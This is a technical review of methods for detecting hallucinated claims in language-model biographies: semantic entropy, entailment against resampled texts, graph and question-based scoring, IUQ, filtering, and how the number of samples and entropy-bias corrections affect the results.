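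*Embedding Semantic Entropy* forms its clusters from embeddings, without an entailment model. This removes one source of error, but Li and Du point out that embeddings can miss contradictions between similar statements, a weakness BERTScore also has.

### From one question to a whole biography

Farquhar and colleagues found that the simplest way to extend the method to biographies doesn't work well. That approach is to regenerate each sentence several times from the preceding text and cluster the results, but the new sentences often concern different things. After a sentence about Lindholm's birth, one sample might continue with her family and another with her profession. The entropy would be high even if the model had learned both facts, because it would reflect uncertainty about which fact comes next.

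They therefore fix the topic with questions, in five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims, each written as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, in two batches of three. The instructions ask for varied questions that don't reveal the fact, and for a very short answer to each.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the biography up to the claim, but not the claim itself.
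4. The program adds the original claim to the three new answers, clusters all four, and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average of the six entropies is the claim's score.

Adding the original claim to the new answers ties the score to what the biography states. Suppose the original claim named Lund but all three new answers named Uppsala. The new answers alone would have an entropy of 0, and adding the claim would raise it to 0.56. Including the claim also helps reveal questions that the model has interpreted in a way unrelated to the claim.

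Because the prompt includes the earlier text, an error near the start could affect later answers. If the biography has wrongly placed Lindholm at Uppsala, the model may be more likely to name Uppsala when asked where she first taught. The answers would then agree partly because they were all generated from a prompt containing the same error.

For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used DeBERTa as the entailment classifier because it gave a higher AUROC on their training data than the alternatives. DeBERTa misses some real entailments, so they relaxed the test to put two answers in the same cluster if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule groups "1974" with "12 March 1974", which fixes the BSkyB problem.

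However, the looser relation isn't transitive. "1974" is compatible with both "12 March 1974" and "3 May 1974", but those two dates contradict each other. If "1974" comes first, both dates join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "12 March 1974" comes first and "3 May 1974" second, they form separate clusters, "1974" joins the first, and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du criticise one-at-a-time clustering for this kind of sensitivity to order.

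GPT-4 often declined to answer. Ordinary clustering would treat three answers of "unknown" as agreement and give a low entropy, because they mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assigned the maximum entropy to any question where more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". This makes sense because a model that states a fact in a biography but can't repeat it when asked directly probably guessed. But a newer model might decline using different phrases, which the rule would miss.

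### Badly aimed questions

Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every split of a biography into claims, but they say the main source of errors was writing the questions. A small reimplementation by Schrier (2024), in *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy*, shows what can go wrong. Schrier had GPT-4o write a short biography of Schrier and judged it reasonably correct. One claim was that Schrier is a professor of chemistry at Fordham University. The table gives the six questions in shortened form. The second column gives the short answer GPT-4o wrote with each question, which Schrier used instead of the full claim.

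| Question | Answer written with the question | Three new answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Schrier teach? | Fordham University | Fordham University (all three) | 0 |
| What is Schrier's academic position? | Professor of Chemistry | Professor at Fordham University; a different college; chair of the chemistry department at Fordham | 1.39 |
| At which university is Schrier a professor? | Fordham University | Fordham University (two); a different college | 0.56 |
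| What subject does Schrier teach? | Chemistry | Chemistry (all three) | 0 |
| With which university is Schrier affiliated? | Fordham University | Fordham University (all three) | 0 |
| What is Schrier's role there? | Professor | Professor at Fordham University (all three) | 0.56 |

The average entropy is 0.42, mostly because of the second question, which several different answers could satisfy. The last question raises the average only because Schrier used the strict two-way test, under which "Professor" does not entail "Professor at Fordham University". The looser rule would probably reduce that question's entropy to 0. Schrier also noticed that a full-sentence claim and a one-word answer fail the strict test, which is another reason to relax it.

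Schrier pooled all 24 answers before clustering them, which produced an entropy of 1.56. As a result, "Chemistry" and "Fordham University" counted as a disagreement, although they answer different questions. The original procedure avoids this by clustering the answers to each question separately and then averaging the entropies.

### How many model calls a biography needs

Each claim takes two calls to write the questions and 18 to answer them, or 20 in all. Writing the biography and splitting it into claims adds two calls per biography. The biographies in Farquhar and colleagues' test contained about seven claims each, so one biography needs about 2 + 7 × 20 = 142 calls. A biography with 30 claims would need 602. Some services can return several answers to one request, which would reduce the 142 calls to 58 requests, but the model would still generate the same number of answers.

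Clustering the answers takes additional computation. Four answers require three to six comparisons, each in both directions, so the 42 questions for a seven-claim biography take 252 to 504 runs of the entailment classifier. Each run takes little compute because the classifier is small, but the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers, and ten answers could need as many as 45. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical correction that allows fewer samples.

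For comparison, SelfCheckGPT's prompted scorer needs 181 calls for an eight-sentence passage: one for the main response, 20 for the samples and 160 for the comparisons. The two methods need similar amounts of computing for short biographies. Semantic entropy generates much less text per call, since its answers are only a few words long, but its prompts repeat the earlier part of the biography each time. Farquhar and colleagues estimate in their blog post that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer, but that estimate applies to single questions.

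### The FactualBio experiment

FactualBio, the biography test set, contains 150 hand-marked claims about 21 people, and 45 of the claims are false. Farquhar and colleagues drew the people at random from WikiBio, which is also the source of the SelfCheckGPT biographies. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the texts, which averaged only 442 characters, or about 70 words.

The researchers compared semantic entropy with two baselines. The first, a simple self-check, gives GPT-4 the text so far and the claim, and asks whether the claim is likely to be true. The second, a version of P(True), generates questions and resampled answers in the same way as semantic entropy. It then shows them to GPT-4 as brainstormed ideas and asks whether the original answer is true. The score is the share of "yes" replies when this prompt is repeated ten times.

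P(True) is the more informative comparison because both methods start from the same kind of evidence and differ only in how they use it. The self-check is at a disadvantage on AUROC because one yes-or-no reply divides the claims into two groups, and claims within a group are tied.

The paper gives the AUROC values only in a bar chart, but it describes semantic entropy's score as substantially higher than both baselines. Semantic entropy also scored substantially higher on a second measure, the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). To calculate it, the researchers remove the most suspect claims, measure the accuracy of the rest, and repeat this for different cut-offs. Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy until 20% of the claims had been removed, after which P(True) was slightly ahead.

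Twenty percent of the 150 claims is 30. Among the remaining 120, one error changes accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so P(True)'s narrow lead may come from one or two claims. AUROC is also imprecise on a set this small. If a detector scored 0.75 on 45 false and 105 true claims, a standard approximation would put the 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.66 to 0.84. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the claims come from only 21 biographies and errors about the same person tend to be related. Comparing two detectors on the same claims is somewhat more reliable than this interval suggests, since both are scored on the same easy and hard cases.

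FactualBio is evidence that, in 2023, semantic entropy could pick out many of GPT-4's errors about little-covered people, and probably did so better than asking GPT-4 directly. The set is too small to establish how large the advantage was, and it can't show whether the method works on long biographies or on people without a Wikipedia page.

A more recent test on the same data gives a different order. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) uses semantic entropy to reject doubtful passages while a model is still writing. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, the paper tested detectors on FactualBio with Qwen3-32B, an open model. The self-check had an AUROC of 0.576, the original form of semantic entropy 0.662, and P(True) 0.698. With 150 claims, the gap between the last two is too small to rank them with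 confidence, but semantic entropy did not repeat its clear lead of 2024. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the claims, so if Qwen3-32B supplied the new answers, they reflect a different model's uncertainty.

Li and colleagues also modified the method, which raised its AUROC to 0.729. According to Paper Notes, they mostly changed the questions. Each claim comes with the name of the person or thing it is about, which makes the question less ambiguous, and the model has to list every valid answer instead of choosing one. If Lindholm worked at two universities, an ordinary question about her employer could get either name as an answer and produce a high entropy for a true claim. With the new instruction, each answer should list both. But the questions still take a lot of computation and can easily go wrong. Earlier in 2026, Bouchard and colleagues had found that checking claims directly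 against resampled biographies worked at least as well as more complex ways of scoring claims.

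## Splitting a biography into claims and matching them to samples

Suppose a main response says "Marta Lindholm, a Swedish botanist, took her doctorate at Uppsala and died in 1974." Her nationality and profession are right, but the university and the year of death are wrong. A single score for the sentence can't separate the true details from the false ones, and deleting the sentence removes both. Such mixed sentences are common. In the biographies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for Bouchard and colleagues, Wikipedia supported 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences, so many of the unsupported sentences must have contained true claims.

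Bouchard and colleagues therefore had a language model split each biography before scoring it. They told the model to put one fact in each claim and to use the person's name instead of a pronoun, so that the claim would make sense by itself. The sentence about Lindholm might become five claims:

- Marta Lindholm was Swedish.
- Marta Lindholm was a botanist.
- Marta Lindholm took a doctorate.
- Marta Lindholm took her doctorate at Uppsala.
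- Marta Lindholm died in 1974.

The third and fourth claims overlap. The prompt's example also has overlapping claims, about an astronaut who was "the Command Module Pilot", then the pilot "for the Apollo 11 mission", then the pilot for that mission "in 1969". If the mission were wrong, the last two claims would both be false, so one mistake can count more than once in the results.

The splitting seems reliable. Two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 texts, three of them biographies. One claim misreported the text, 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences, and the model missed only three claims. Claims are also easier to label than sentences. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims both graded, more than they did on sentences.

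Sawczyn and colleagues split text into triples, such as (Marta Lindholm, died in, 1974), and measured how much worse detection gets when triples take their scores from whole sentences. They took 5,488 triples from the GPT-3 biographies and had GPT-4o label them. Checking each triple against the samples gave an AUC-PR of 93.41. Assigning each triple the average SelfCheckGPT score of the sentences that contained it gave 86.18, and random scores gave 65.79. Sawczyn and colleagues concede that the comparison could seem unfair to SelfCheckGPT, because they used it to score sentences when the task was to score triples. But a reader who has only sentence scores has to judge triples the same way.

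### Four ways to score a claim

The simplest method tests each claim against each whole sample. An entailment classifier reads the sample and the claim and estimates the probability that the sample entails the claim. The score is the average over the m samples:

Score(claim) = (1/m) × Σ P(sample j entails claim), summed over j = 1 to m

A high score means the samples support the claim, which is the reverse of SelfCheckGPT's scale. If three of ten samples entail "Lindholm was born in Kalmar" with a probability of 0.95, and the other seven name other towns and get 0.01, the score is (3 × 0.95 + 7 × 0.01) / 10, or 0.29.

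A second method also splits the samples into claims. It compares the original claim with every claim in a sample, keeps the best match, and averages the best matches across samples. The classifier works better on two short texts than on a short claim and a whole biography, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore version uses the same method with sentences instead of claims.

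Another option is to turn the claim into a question and check whether the model answers it consistently, as semantic entropy does. Bouchard and colleagues wrote one question per claim, had the model answer it six times, and compared the first answer with the other five.

The last method builds a graph. It pools the different claims from all the samples, draws a point for every claim and every sample, and connects a claim to each sample that entails it. Counting a claim's connections gives the same information as testing it against each sample directly. Other measures also take account of a claim's neighbours. One of them, closeness centrality, adds up the number of steps from the claim to every other point and divides the smallest possible total by the result:

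Closeness(claim) = (m + 2 × (number of claims − 1)) / (sum of distances to all other points)

Suppose there are three samples and four claims. All three samples say Lindholm was a botanist, samples 1 and 2 say she was born in Kalmar, only sample 1 says she studied mosses, and only sample 3 says she died in 1974. The smallest possible total distance from a claim to the other nodes is 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. The total is 15 for the moss claim, which scores 9/15 = 0.60, and 17 for the year of death, which scores 9/17 = 0.53. Direct counting would score both claims 1/3, since each appears in one sample. The moss claim scores higher on the graph because the other claims in its biography have more support. This could help if some samples are more reliable overall than others, but it could also raise the score of a false claim that appears alongside true ones.

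### When a sample says nothing about the fact

A sample can contradict a claim by giving a different fact, or it can omit the topic. A contradiction is fairly clear evidence that the model is unsure. An omission may only mean that the biography was too short to cover the topic, and each scorer handles omissions differently.

Suppose Lindholm catalogued the mosses of Öland, an island near Kalmar, but never won a medal. The main response includes both the catalogue and a medal, and gives 1974 as the year of her death. For a sample that omits a fact, assume the classifier probabilities from the earlier SelfCheckGPT example, which were 0.90 for neutral, 0.06 for contradiction and 0.04 for entailment. For a sample that repeats the fact, assume 0.96 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. For a sample that contradicts it, assume 0.01 for entailment and 0.97 for contradiction. The table gives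 every result as a suspicion score, so plain entailment appears as 1 minus the probability of entailment.

| Claim | Ten samples | Prompted model | SelfCheckGPT's entailment scorer | Plain entailment | Contradiction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She catalogued the mosses of Öland (true) | 2 repeat it, 8 omit it | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| She won a medal in 1962 (false) | 10 omit it | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
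| She died in 1974 (false) | 1 repeats it, 8 give other years, 1 omits it | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The prompted scorer counts an omission fully against the claim, and plain entailment does almost the same, so both flag the claim about mosses at a threshold of 0.5. SelfCheckGPT's entailment scorer ignores the neutral class, so its score for an omission can depend on a tiny difference between the entailment and contradiction probabilities. If the classifier had given 0.04 to contradiction and 0.06 to entailment, an omission would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.60, and the invented medal would have passed. Scoring contradiction alone passes the claim about mosses, but it also passes the medal, because the other biographies don't mention a medal and so can't contradict the claim.

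Minor details, such as a short appointment, a lesser-known book or a place where someone did fieldwork, are the true claims most likely to look poorly supported. A short biography has to leave most of them out, so many will be missing from most samples even when the model would repeat them if asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies had about 80 words and 22 claims each, and the samples for one person together contained about three times as many different claims as the main response. If ten samples of 22 claims each cover about 66 different claims, each claim appears in only 3.3 samples on average.

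Bouchard and colleagues' results still favour counting omissions against a claim. Across five models, plain entailment had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 when the neutral class was left out and 0.63 to 0.73 when only contradiction was scored. This is probably because many invented details, like the medal, appear only once, so a scorer that looks only for contradictions misses them.

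But the labels may exaggerate this advantage. As in FActScore, the grader rejected anything absent from the person's Wikipedia article, and minor details that the samples omit are probably more likely to be missing from the article too. If the article left out the mosses of Öland, plain entailment would get credit for flagging a true claim. Bouchard and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

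### Direct comparison against graphs and questions

Their experiment, published in February 2026, covered 500 people, five models and ten samples per person. It compared more ways of scoring claims on the same biographies than earlier studies had. The researchers excluded subjective claims, such as claims that someone was influential, and scored the rest. The table shows the AUROC of direct entailment and of the best scorer in each of the other two families, along with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

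| Model | Supported claims | Direct entailment | Best graph score | Best question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 |

The graph measures scored higher than direct entailment by less than 0.01 for every model. Even this margin overstates their advantage, because the column shows whichever of five graph measures turned out best. On AUC-PR, with true claims as the positive class, direct entailment scored highest for all five models. The graph's extra structure seems to add very little to a count of how many samples support a claim.

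Splitting, by contrast, made a clear difference. Direct entailment's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.12 higher for claims than for whole sentences. Ranking claims and ranking sentences are different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure improvement alone, but splitting also improved the scores for whole biographies. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores for each biography, the average correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 when they applied the same scorer to sentences.

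Semantic entropy, the question-based method, did poorly throughout, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63. For four of the five models, it did worse than asking the model to rate its confidence in the claim on a six-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

### Why claim size matters for questions

This seems to conflict with Farquhar and colleagues' result on FactualBio, where semantic entropy clearly beat asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. Bouchard and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the size of the claims.

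The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is hard to turn into a good test question. The obvious choice is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model with accurate information about her could give a different correct answer each time, and the detector would treat the variation as a sign of error. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question already contains the claim, so a consistent "yes" is little evidence against a hallucination. A detector can instead use the full sentence from the biography, which lists all five professions, and ask "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" The correct answer is then the same list every time.

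FactualBio's biographies averaged about ten words per claim, compared with fewer than five in the newer study. A ten-word claim can include more of the details that narrow a question to one answer.

The newer study also contains some direct evidence for this explanation. When Bouchard and colleagues wrote questions from whole sentences, semantic entropy's AUROC rose for all five models, to between 0.63 and 0.69. The other question-based scorers also did better on sentences than on claims, whereas direct entailment and the models' own confidence ratings did worse. But they used two questions per sentence and one per claim, so part of the rise may come from the extra question.

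Two other differences probably matter. Farquhar and colleagues averaged over six questions, which reduces the effect of a bad question. They also included the original claim among the answers before measuring disagreement. Bouchard and colleagues compared the new answers only with each other, so their method would miss a claim that all the new answers contradicted in the same way.

The two studies also compared semantic entropy with different methods. Farquhar and colleagues never compared it with direct entailment, so their FactualBio results provide no evidence that using questions is better than checking claims against whole samples. Bouchard and colleagues suggest testing claims of intermediate size on the newer biographies as a next step, which neither study did.

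### What the methods cost

Direct entailment also takes the least computation to score claims. The next table gives approximate figures for a biography with 25 claims and ten samples in addition to the main response. The question method uses one question and six answers per claim. The numbers of calls come from Bouchard and colleagues' formulas, except for nearest-claim matching, where the figure assumes one call to split each text.

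| Method | Calls to a language model | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct entailment | 11 | 250 |
| Nearest claim in each sample | 21 | 6,250 |
| Graph | 31 | 750 |
| Questions | 176 | 125 |

Direct entailment needs ten calls to generate the samples and one to split the main response into claims. The question method needs half as many comparisons but 16 times as many calls, which are the more expensive part. The graph method also needs calls to split the samples and merge their claims into one list. Comparing each claim in the main response with every claim in ten samples takes 6,250 comparisons if each text has 25 claims. Bouchard and colleagues considered that too many and tested only the version that compares sentences, which had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70, no better than comparing sentences with whole samples.

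For one model's 500 biographies, the comparisons took about 2.5 hours with direct entailment and 7.5 hours with graphs on a single Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor. This doesn't include the time the language models took to write. Five samples did almost as well as ten, so a practical system could take less time.

### Adding questions to direct entailment: IUQ

Questions may still be useful alongside samples, because a direct question forces the model to address a fact that a short biography could omit. They can also take a claim out of its story. Once a biography has called someone an architect, the model tends to add buildings and architecture prizes to match, and several samples can make the same wrong start. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, designed a detector to test whether a claim still holds when the story is gone. The name stands for Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification.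 It works as follows:

1. The model writes five biographies at temperature 1 and splits them into claims.
2. A claim's support is the share of the five biographies that entail it, including the one it came from.
3. The model writes up to three questions for each claim and answers each one three times in a separate session, without the biography.
4. The model estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The detector subtracts the average contradiction from 1 to get the claim's faithfulness.
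5. The final score combines support with faithfulness. Low faithfulness also counts against later claims, with an effect that fades exponentially with distance.

As printed, the formula in the last step multiplies support by accumulated unfaithfulness, so a claim would become more uncertain as its support rose. The paper's worked example suggests that contradictory answers should instead reduce the credit a claim gets from its support.

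Llama 3.3 70B wrote a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, that described him as an Irish architect. All 11 of its claims were false. Three of the five sampled biographies supported the claim that he was an architect, so direct comparison gave it a score of 0.60. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The estimated contradictions were 0.5, 1 and 1, which gave a faithfulness of 1 − 2.5/3, or 0.17. None of the answers was right, but their disagreement lowered the score of a false claim that had looked fairly safe when compared with the samples.

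Another claim shows why the detector keeps both signals. The biography included an architecture award for Byrne, and the separate answers named different awards. Since one person can win several, the model rated these answers as barely contradicting the claim, and faithfulness was fairly high at 0.72. But only one of the five biographies mentioned the award, so support was 0.20.

Fan and colleagues tested the method with six models on biographies of 50 people from the FActScore project, using GPT-4o to label the claims. These are the AUROC scores.

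| Method | Lowest of six models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy of the separate answers | 0.617 | 0.838 | 0.705 |
| Support alone | 0.732 | 0.901 | 0.833 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.749 | 0.929 | 0.841 |
| IUQ | 0.748 | 0.932 | 0.864 |

The order matches Bouchard and colleagues' results on the main point, that a score taken only from the answers to questions did much worse than direct comparison with whole biographies. The results for GPT-4o were also similar, at 0.73 for support here and 0.72 for direct entailment there, although the two studies used different judges and numbers of samples.

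Checking for contradiction as well as support raised the AUROC for all six models, by about 0.03 on average. For GPT-4o, the gain was only 0.016, and closeness centrality did as well as IUQ. With 50 people, small differences between methods could easily depend on which people were included. Fan and colleagues also excluded refusals to answer, so the figures apply only to people the model wrote about.

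It is less clear how much of the gain comes from catching stories that build on an early mistake. Fan and colleagues tested this by comparing the answers with only the claims that came after the one in question, which could not have caused it. The average AUROC fell to 0.846, still above the 0.833 for support alone, so around two fifths of the improvement remained without the earlier claims. Passing low faithfulness on to later claims added little, raising the average for four models from 0.849 to 0.856.

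Fan and colleagues also report that IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method. That baseline includes the tokens they used to check claims against Wikipedia, a step that a user without a reference text would skip. Without those tokens, the three additional stages add about 81%.

### Removing doubtful claims

Once every claim has a score, a system can delete the low-scoring ones and have a language model write a new biography from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues tried this with a range of cut-offs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, dropping the less certain half of the claims raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90.

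That is a large improvement, but the filter also removed many true claims. Of 100 claims, about 72 were true and 28 false. The 50 that remained included about 45 true claims and 5 false ones. The filter had removed 23 false claims and 27 true ones, so more than half of the deleted claims were correct by the study's labels. Many of them were probably minor details that few samples repeated.

The outcome is worse for the four claims about the botanist Lindholm from the start of this report. All ten samples repeated her Swedish nationality and the false doctorate from Uppsala, three repeated her true birthplace, and one repeated the false year of death. Dropping the two least repeated claims would remove her birthplace but keep the doctorate, so half the remaining claims would still be false.

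If the new biography gives no year of death, a reader can't tell whether the model never supplied one or the detector rejected it, and might even conclude that Lindholm is still alive. An editor could have used the doubtful claims to decide what to look up. The rewritten text also reads smoothly and gives no sign that about one claim in ten is still wrong. Bouchard and colleagues warn that such text can seem more trustworthy than it is, because the system filters doubtful claims without flagging them. Their software therefore keeps the original biography and lists each claim with its score and whether it was removed.

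Marking claims in place would preserve more information, as long as the marks don't suggest more precision than the scores have. When Bouchard and colleagues treated direct entailment scores as probabilities that claims were true, the scores were off by 10 to 15 percentage points on average. They are better suited to deciding which claims to check first than to telling a reader that a birthplace is 70% certain.

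A system can also ask a model to correct the doubtful claims. Sawczyn and colleagues gave GPT-4o the GPT-3 biographies and asked it to fix them from its own knowledge. With no hints, 23% of the corrected sentences were factual. Adding a list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%, relative gains of 10.6% and 35.5%. The researchers had chosen the detectors' thresholds on the same biographies, which may overstate both gains. Listing suspect facts clearly helped more than listing suspect sentences, but 64% of the sentences were still wrong after the best round of corrections.

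## How the number of samples and the temperature change the result

All the scores described so far depend on the number of samples and the temperature. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often a claim appears in the model's output, while changing the temperature changes that frequency itself.

### How often a falsehood survives every sample

Suppose a model names Uppsala as the place of Marta Lindholm's doctorate with probability p each time it writes her biography. The claim is false, because she took her doctorate at Lund. Each sample starts afresh from the same prompt, so the draws are independent. Two samples both name Uppsala with probability p × p, and for N samples the chance is

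P(all N samples repeat the claim) = p^N

| Probability p | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A falsehood that the model repeats with probability p = 0.5 almost never appears in all ten of ten samples, but one with p = 0.9 does about a third of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer, a detector would need 29 samples at p = 0.9 and 299 at p = 0.99. At p = 1, taking more samples doesn't help. Real errors can come close to this. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found that models give some wrong answers with high certainty even when they can produce the right ones.

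The expected share of samples that disagree with a claim is 1 − p, however many samples are drawn. With p = 0.9, the suspicion score for Uppsala approaches 0.1 as the samples accumulate, so a detector that flags claims scoring above 0.5 will pass it. A detector that flags any claim contradicted by even one sample would catch Uppsala more often, but it would flag true claims with p = 0.9 just as often.

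More samples help only when the model repeats true claims more often than false ones. Suppose it repeats a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6. The chance that the false claim gets the higher suspicion score, counting ties as half, is 0.65 with one sample, 0.79 with three, 0.86 with five and 0.95 with ten. If both probabilities were 0.9, the chance would be 0.5 for any number of samples.

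### Sample counts in experiments

On real biographies, the benefit of more samples levels off sooner than in the example above. Bouchard and colleagues varied the number of samples for direct entailment, which checks each claim against whole resampled texts. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07. Beyond five, further samples typically added less than 0.01, whereas going from five to ten added 0.08 in the example.

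The difference suggests that most of the remaining mistakes don't come from too few samples. They probably involve true and false claims that the model repeats about equally often. Comparing samples can't distinguish a falsehood that appears in every sample from a well-learned fact, or an invented medal that appears once from a true detail that most short biographies omit.

The sentence scorers in the same study followed a similar pattern, except that extra samples made little or no difference where a scorer performed close to chance. Bouchard and colleagues did not run this test on the graph or question methods, so the advice to stop at about five samples applies only to direct comparison.

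SelfCheckGPT's prompted scorer also loses little accuracy with fewer samples. Manakul and colleagues report that its scores for whole passages have a correlation with human scores of 76.47 with four samples and 78.32 with 20. Using four samples instead of 20 cuts the number of comparisons by 80%. But a passage has about eight sentences, so its score still averages around 32 judgements with four samples. The score for a single sentence averages only four, so it probably loses more accuracy.

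The number of samples has a less consistent effect on short questions. Pawar and colleagues tried 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 answers per question. Ten gave the highest average AUROC across their six text datasets, but the best number varied by dataset, and more answers did not reliably improve the result. Some of that variation is probably noise, because each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions. On a seventh dataset, where models read amounts from images of handwritten cheques, more answers generally improved the best measure of semantic disagreement for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The extra answers made comparatively little difference to methods that also used token probabilities.

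Semantic entropy needs more than two answers. In the results from *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* for three open models on four sets of short questions, the version that only counts answers had an average AUROC of 0.68 with two answers and 0.76 with five. Two answers can only agree or disagree, so every question gets one of two possible scores.

### Why a few answers make entropy too low

A small sample also tends to underestimate semantic entropy. Suppose the model names Uppsala with probability 0.9 and Lund with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33. Four answers can produce these results:

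| Four answers | Chance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.656 | 0 |
| Three and one | 0.295 | 0.56 |
| Two and two | 0.049 | 0.69 |

With four answers, the average entropy is 0.656 × 0 + 0.295 × 0.56 + 0.049 × 0.69, or 0.20. With ten, it rises to 0.27, still below the true value. The estimates are low mainly because a meaning missing from the sample adds nothing to the entropy, even though the model might produce it next time. Four answers also can't give an entropy above ln 4, or 1.39, even if the model has 50 equally likely answers.

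Entropy estimates tend to be too low when they are based on few answers. This bias affects the biography version of semantic entropy more than the version for short questions, because the biography version uses only four answers per question instead of ten. Averaging over six questions per claim reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias, because all six entropies tend to be too low.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the bias by comparing small samples with an estimate from 100 answers, which they treated as the true value. The standard count was too low on average at the usual sample sizes. They also calculated that ten answers should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four, if the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent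 as the first, and so on.

This bias usually lowers scores more for questions with many possible answers, so it pushes the scores of the most doubtful claims closer together. This can affect even a detector that only ranks claims, whose ranking would not change if the bias lowered every score by the same amount.

### Estimating the meanings that never appeared

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happened to catch. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that nobody caught. The Good–Turing method turns this into a formula:

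Coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of answers and f₁ is the number of meanings that appeared exactly once. Coverage estimates how much of the model's total probability belongs to meanings already seen. McCabe and colleagues divide the number of observed meanings, k, by the coverage to estimate the total number:

Estimated meanings = k × n / (n − f₁)

Suppose ten answers about Lindholm's birthplace name Kalmar five times, Växjö three times, and Karlskrona and Lund once each. Then k is 4, f₁ is 2, and coverage is 0.8. The estimated number of meanings is 4 / 0.8, or 5, so more samples would probably turn up about one more town. The formula is exact only if all the meanings are equally likely. Unseen meanings are usually rarer than seen ones, so the estimate may be too low.

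The Chao–Shen estimator, also from ecology, uses coverage to correct the entropy. It multiplies each observed share by the coverage, to leave room for unseen meanings. It then divides each term by the chance that a meaning of that size would appear in the sample at all:

Corrected entropy = −Σ (q × ln q) / (1 − (1 − q)^n), where q = coverage × observed share

In the example, the observed shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.4, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08. A meaning with a probability of 0.08 has only a 57% chance of appearing in ten answers, so dividing by 0.57 nearly doubles its contribution to the entropy. The entropy rises from 1.17 to 1.45.

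The Good–Turing formula can't estimate the number of meanings when all the answers differ, because coverage is then 0 and the formula divides by coverage. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which derives a fractional number of meanings from how strongly the answers entail one another. They use the larger of the two estimates, or only the second when all the answers differ.

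With ten answers, this hybrid estimated entropy more accurately than the standard count for all five models on all four datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 1.68 to 0.80 on a set of biomedical questions, some of which have many correct answers.

The hybrid also detected wrong answers better than the other entropy estimates. The estimated number of meanings alone did better still, so computing an entropy may not be worth the extra work. However, none of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, and the advantage mostly disappeared when Pawar and colleagues tested the same correction on newer models. With GPT-5.4, the correction left the AUROC unchanged to three decimal places on four of seven datasets and changed it by at most 0.025 on the other three.

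The correction helps little with newer models because their wrong answers often all have the same meaning. In that case f₁ is 0, the coverage is 1, and the corrected entropy stays at 0. Ten samples that all name Uppsala have zero entropy whether p is 0.9 or 1.

### Giving harder questions more samples

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* uses a Bayesian method, which does distinguish two identical answers from ten. It starts with a rough belief about the probability of each meaning and updates it after every answer. Suppose there are K possible meanings and meaning j has appeared c_j times in N answers. The simplest version estimates the entropy as

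E[entropy] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ ((c_j + α) / (N + Kα)) × ψ(c_j + α + 1)

The digamma function, ψ, behaves much like a logarithm. The constant α sets the strength of the starting belief, as if the model had already given each meaning α times.

With two possible meanings, Uppsala and Lund, and α set to 1, the estimate is 0.46 after two answers of Uppsala and 0.25 after ten. The standard count gives 0 in both cases, although ten matching answers are much better evidence of a stable claim than two.

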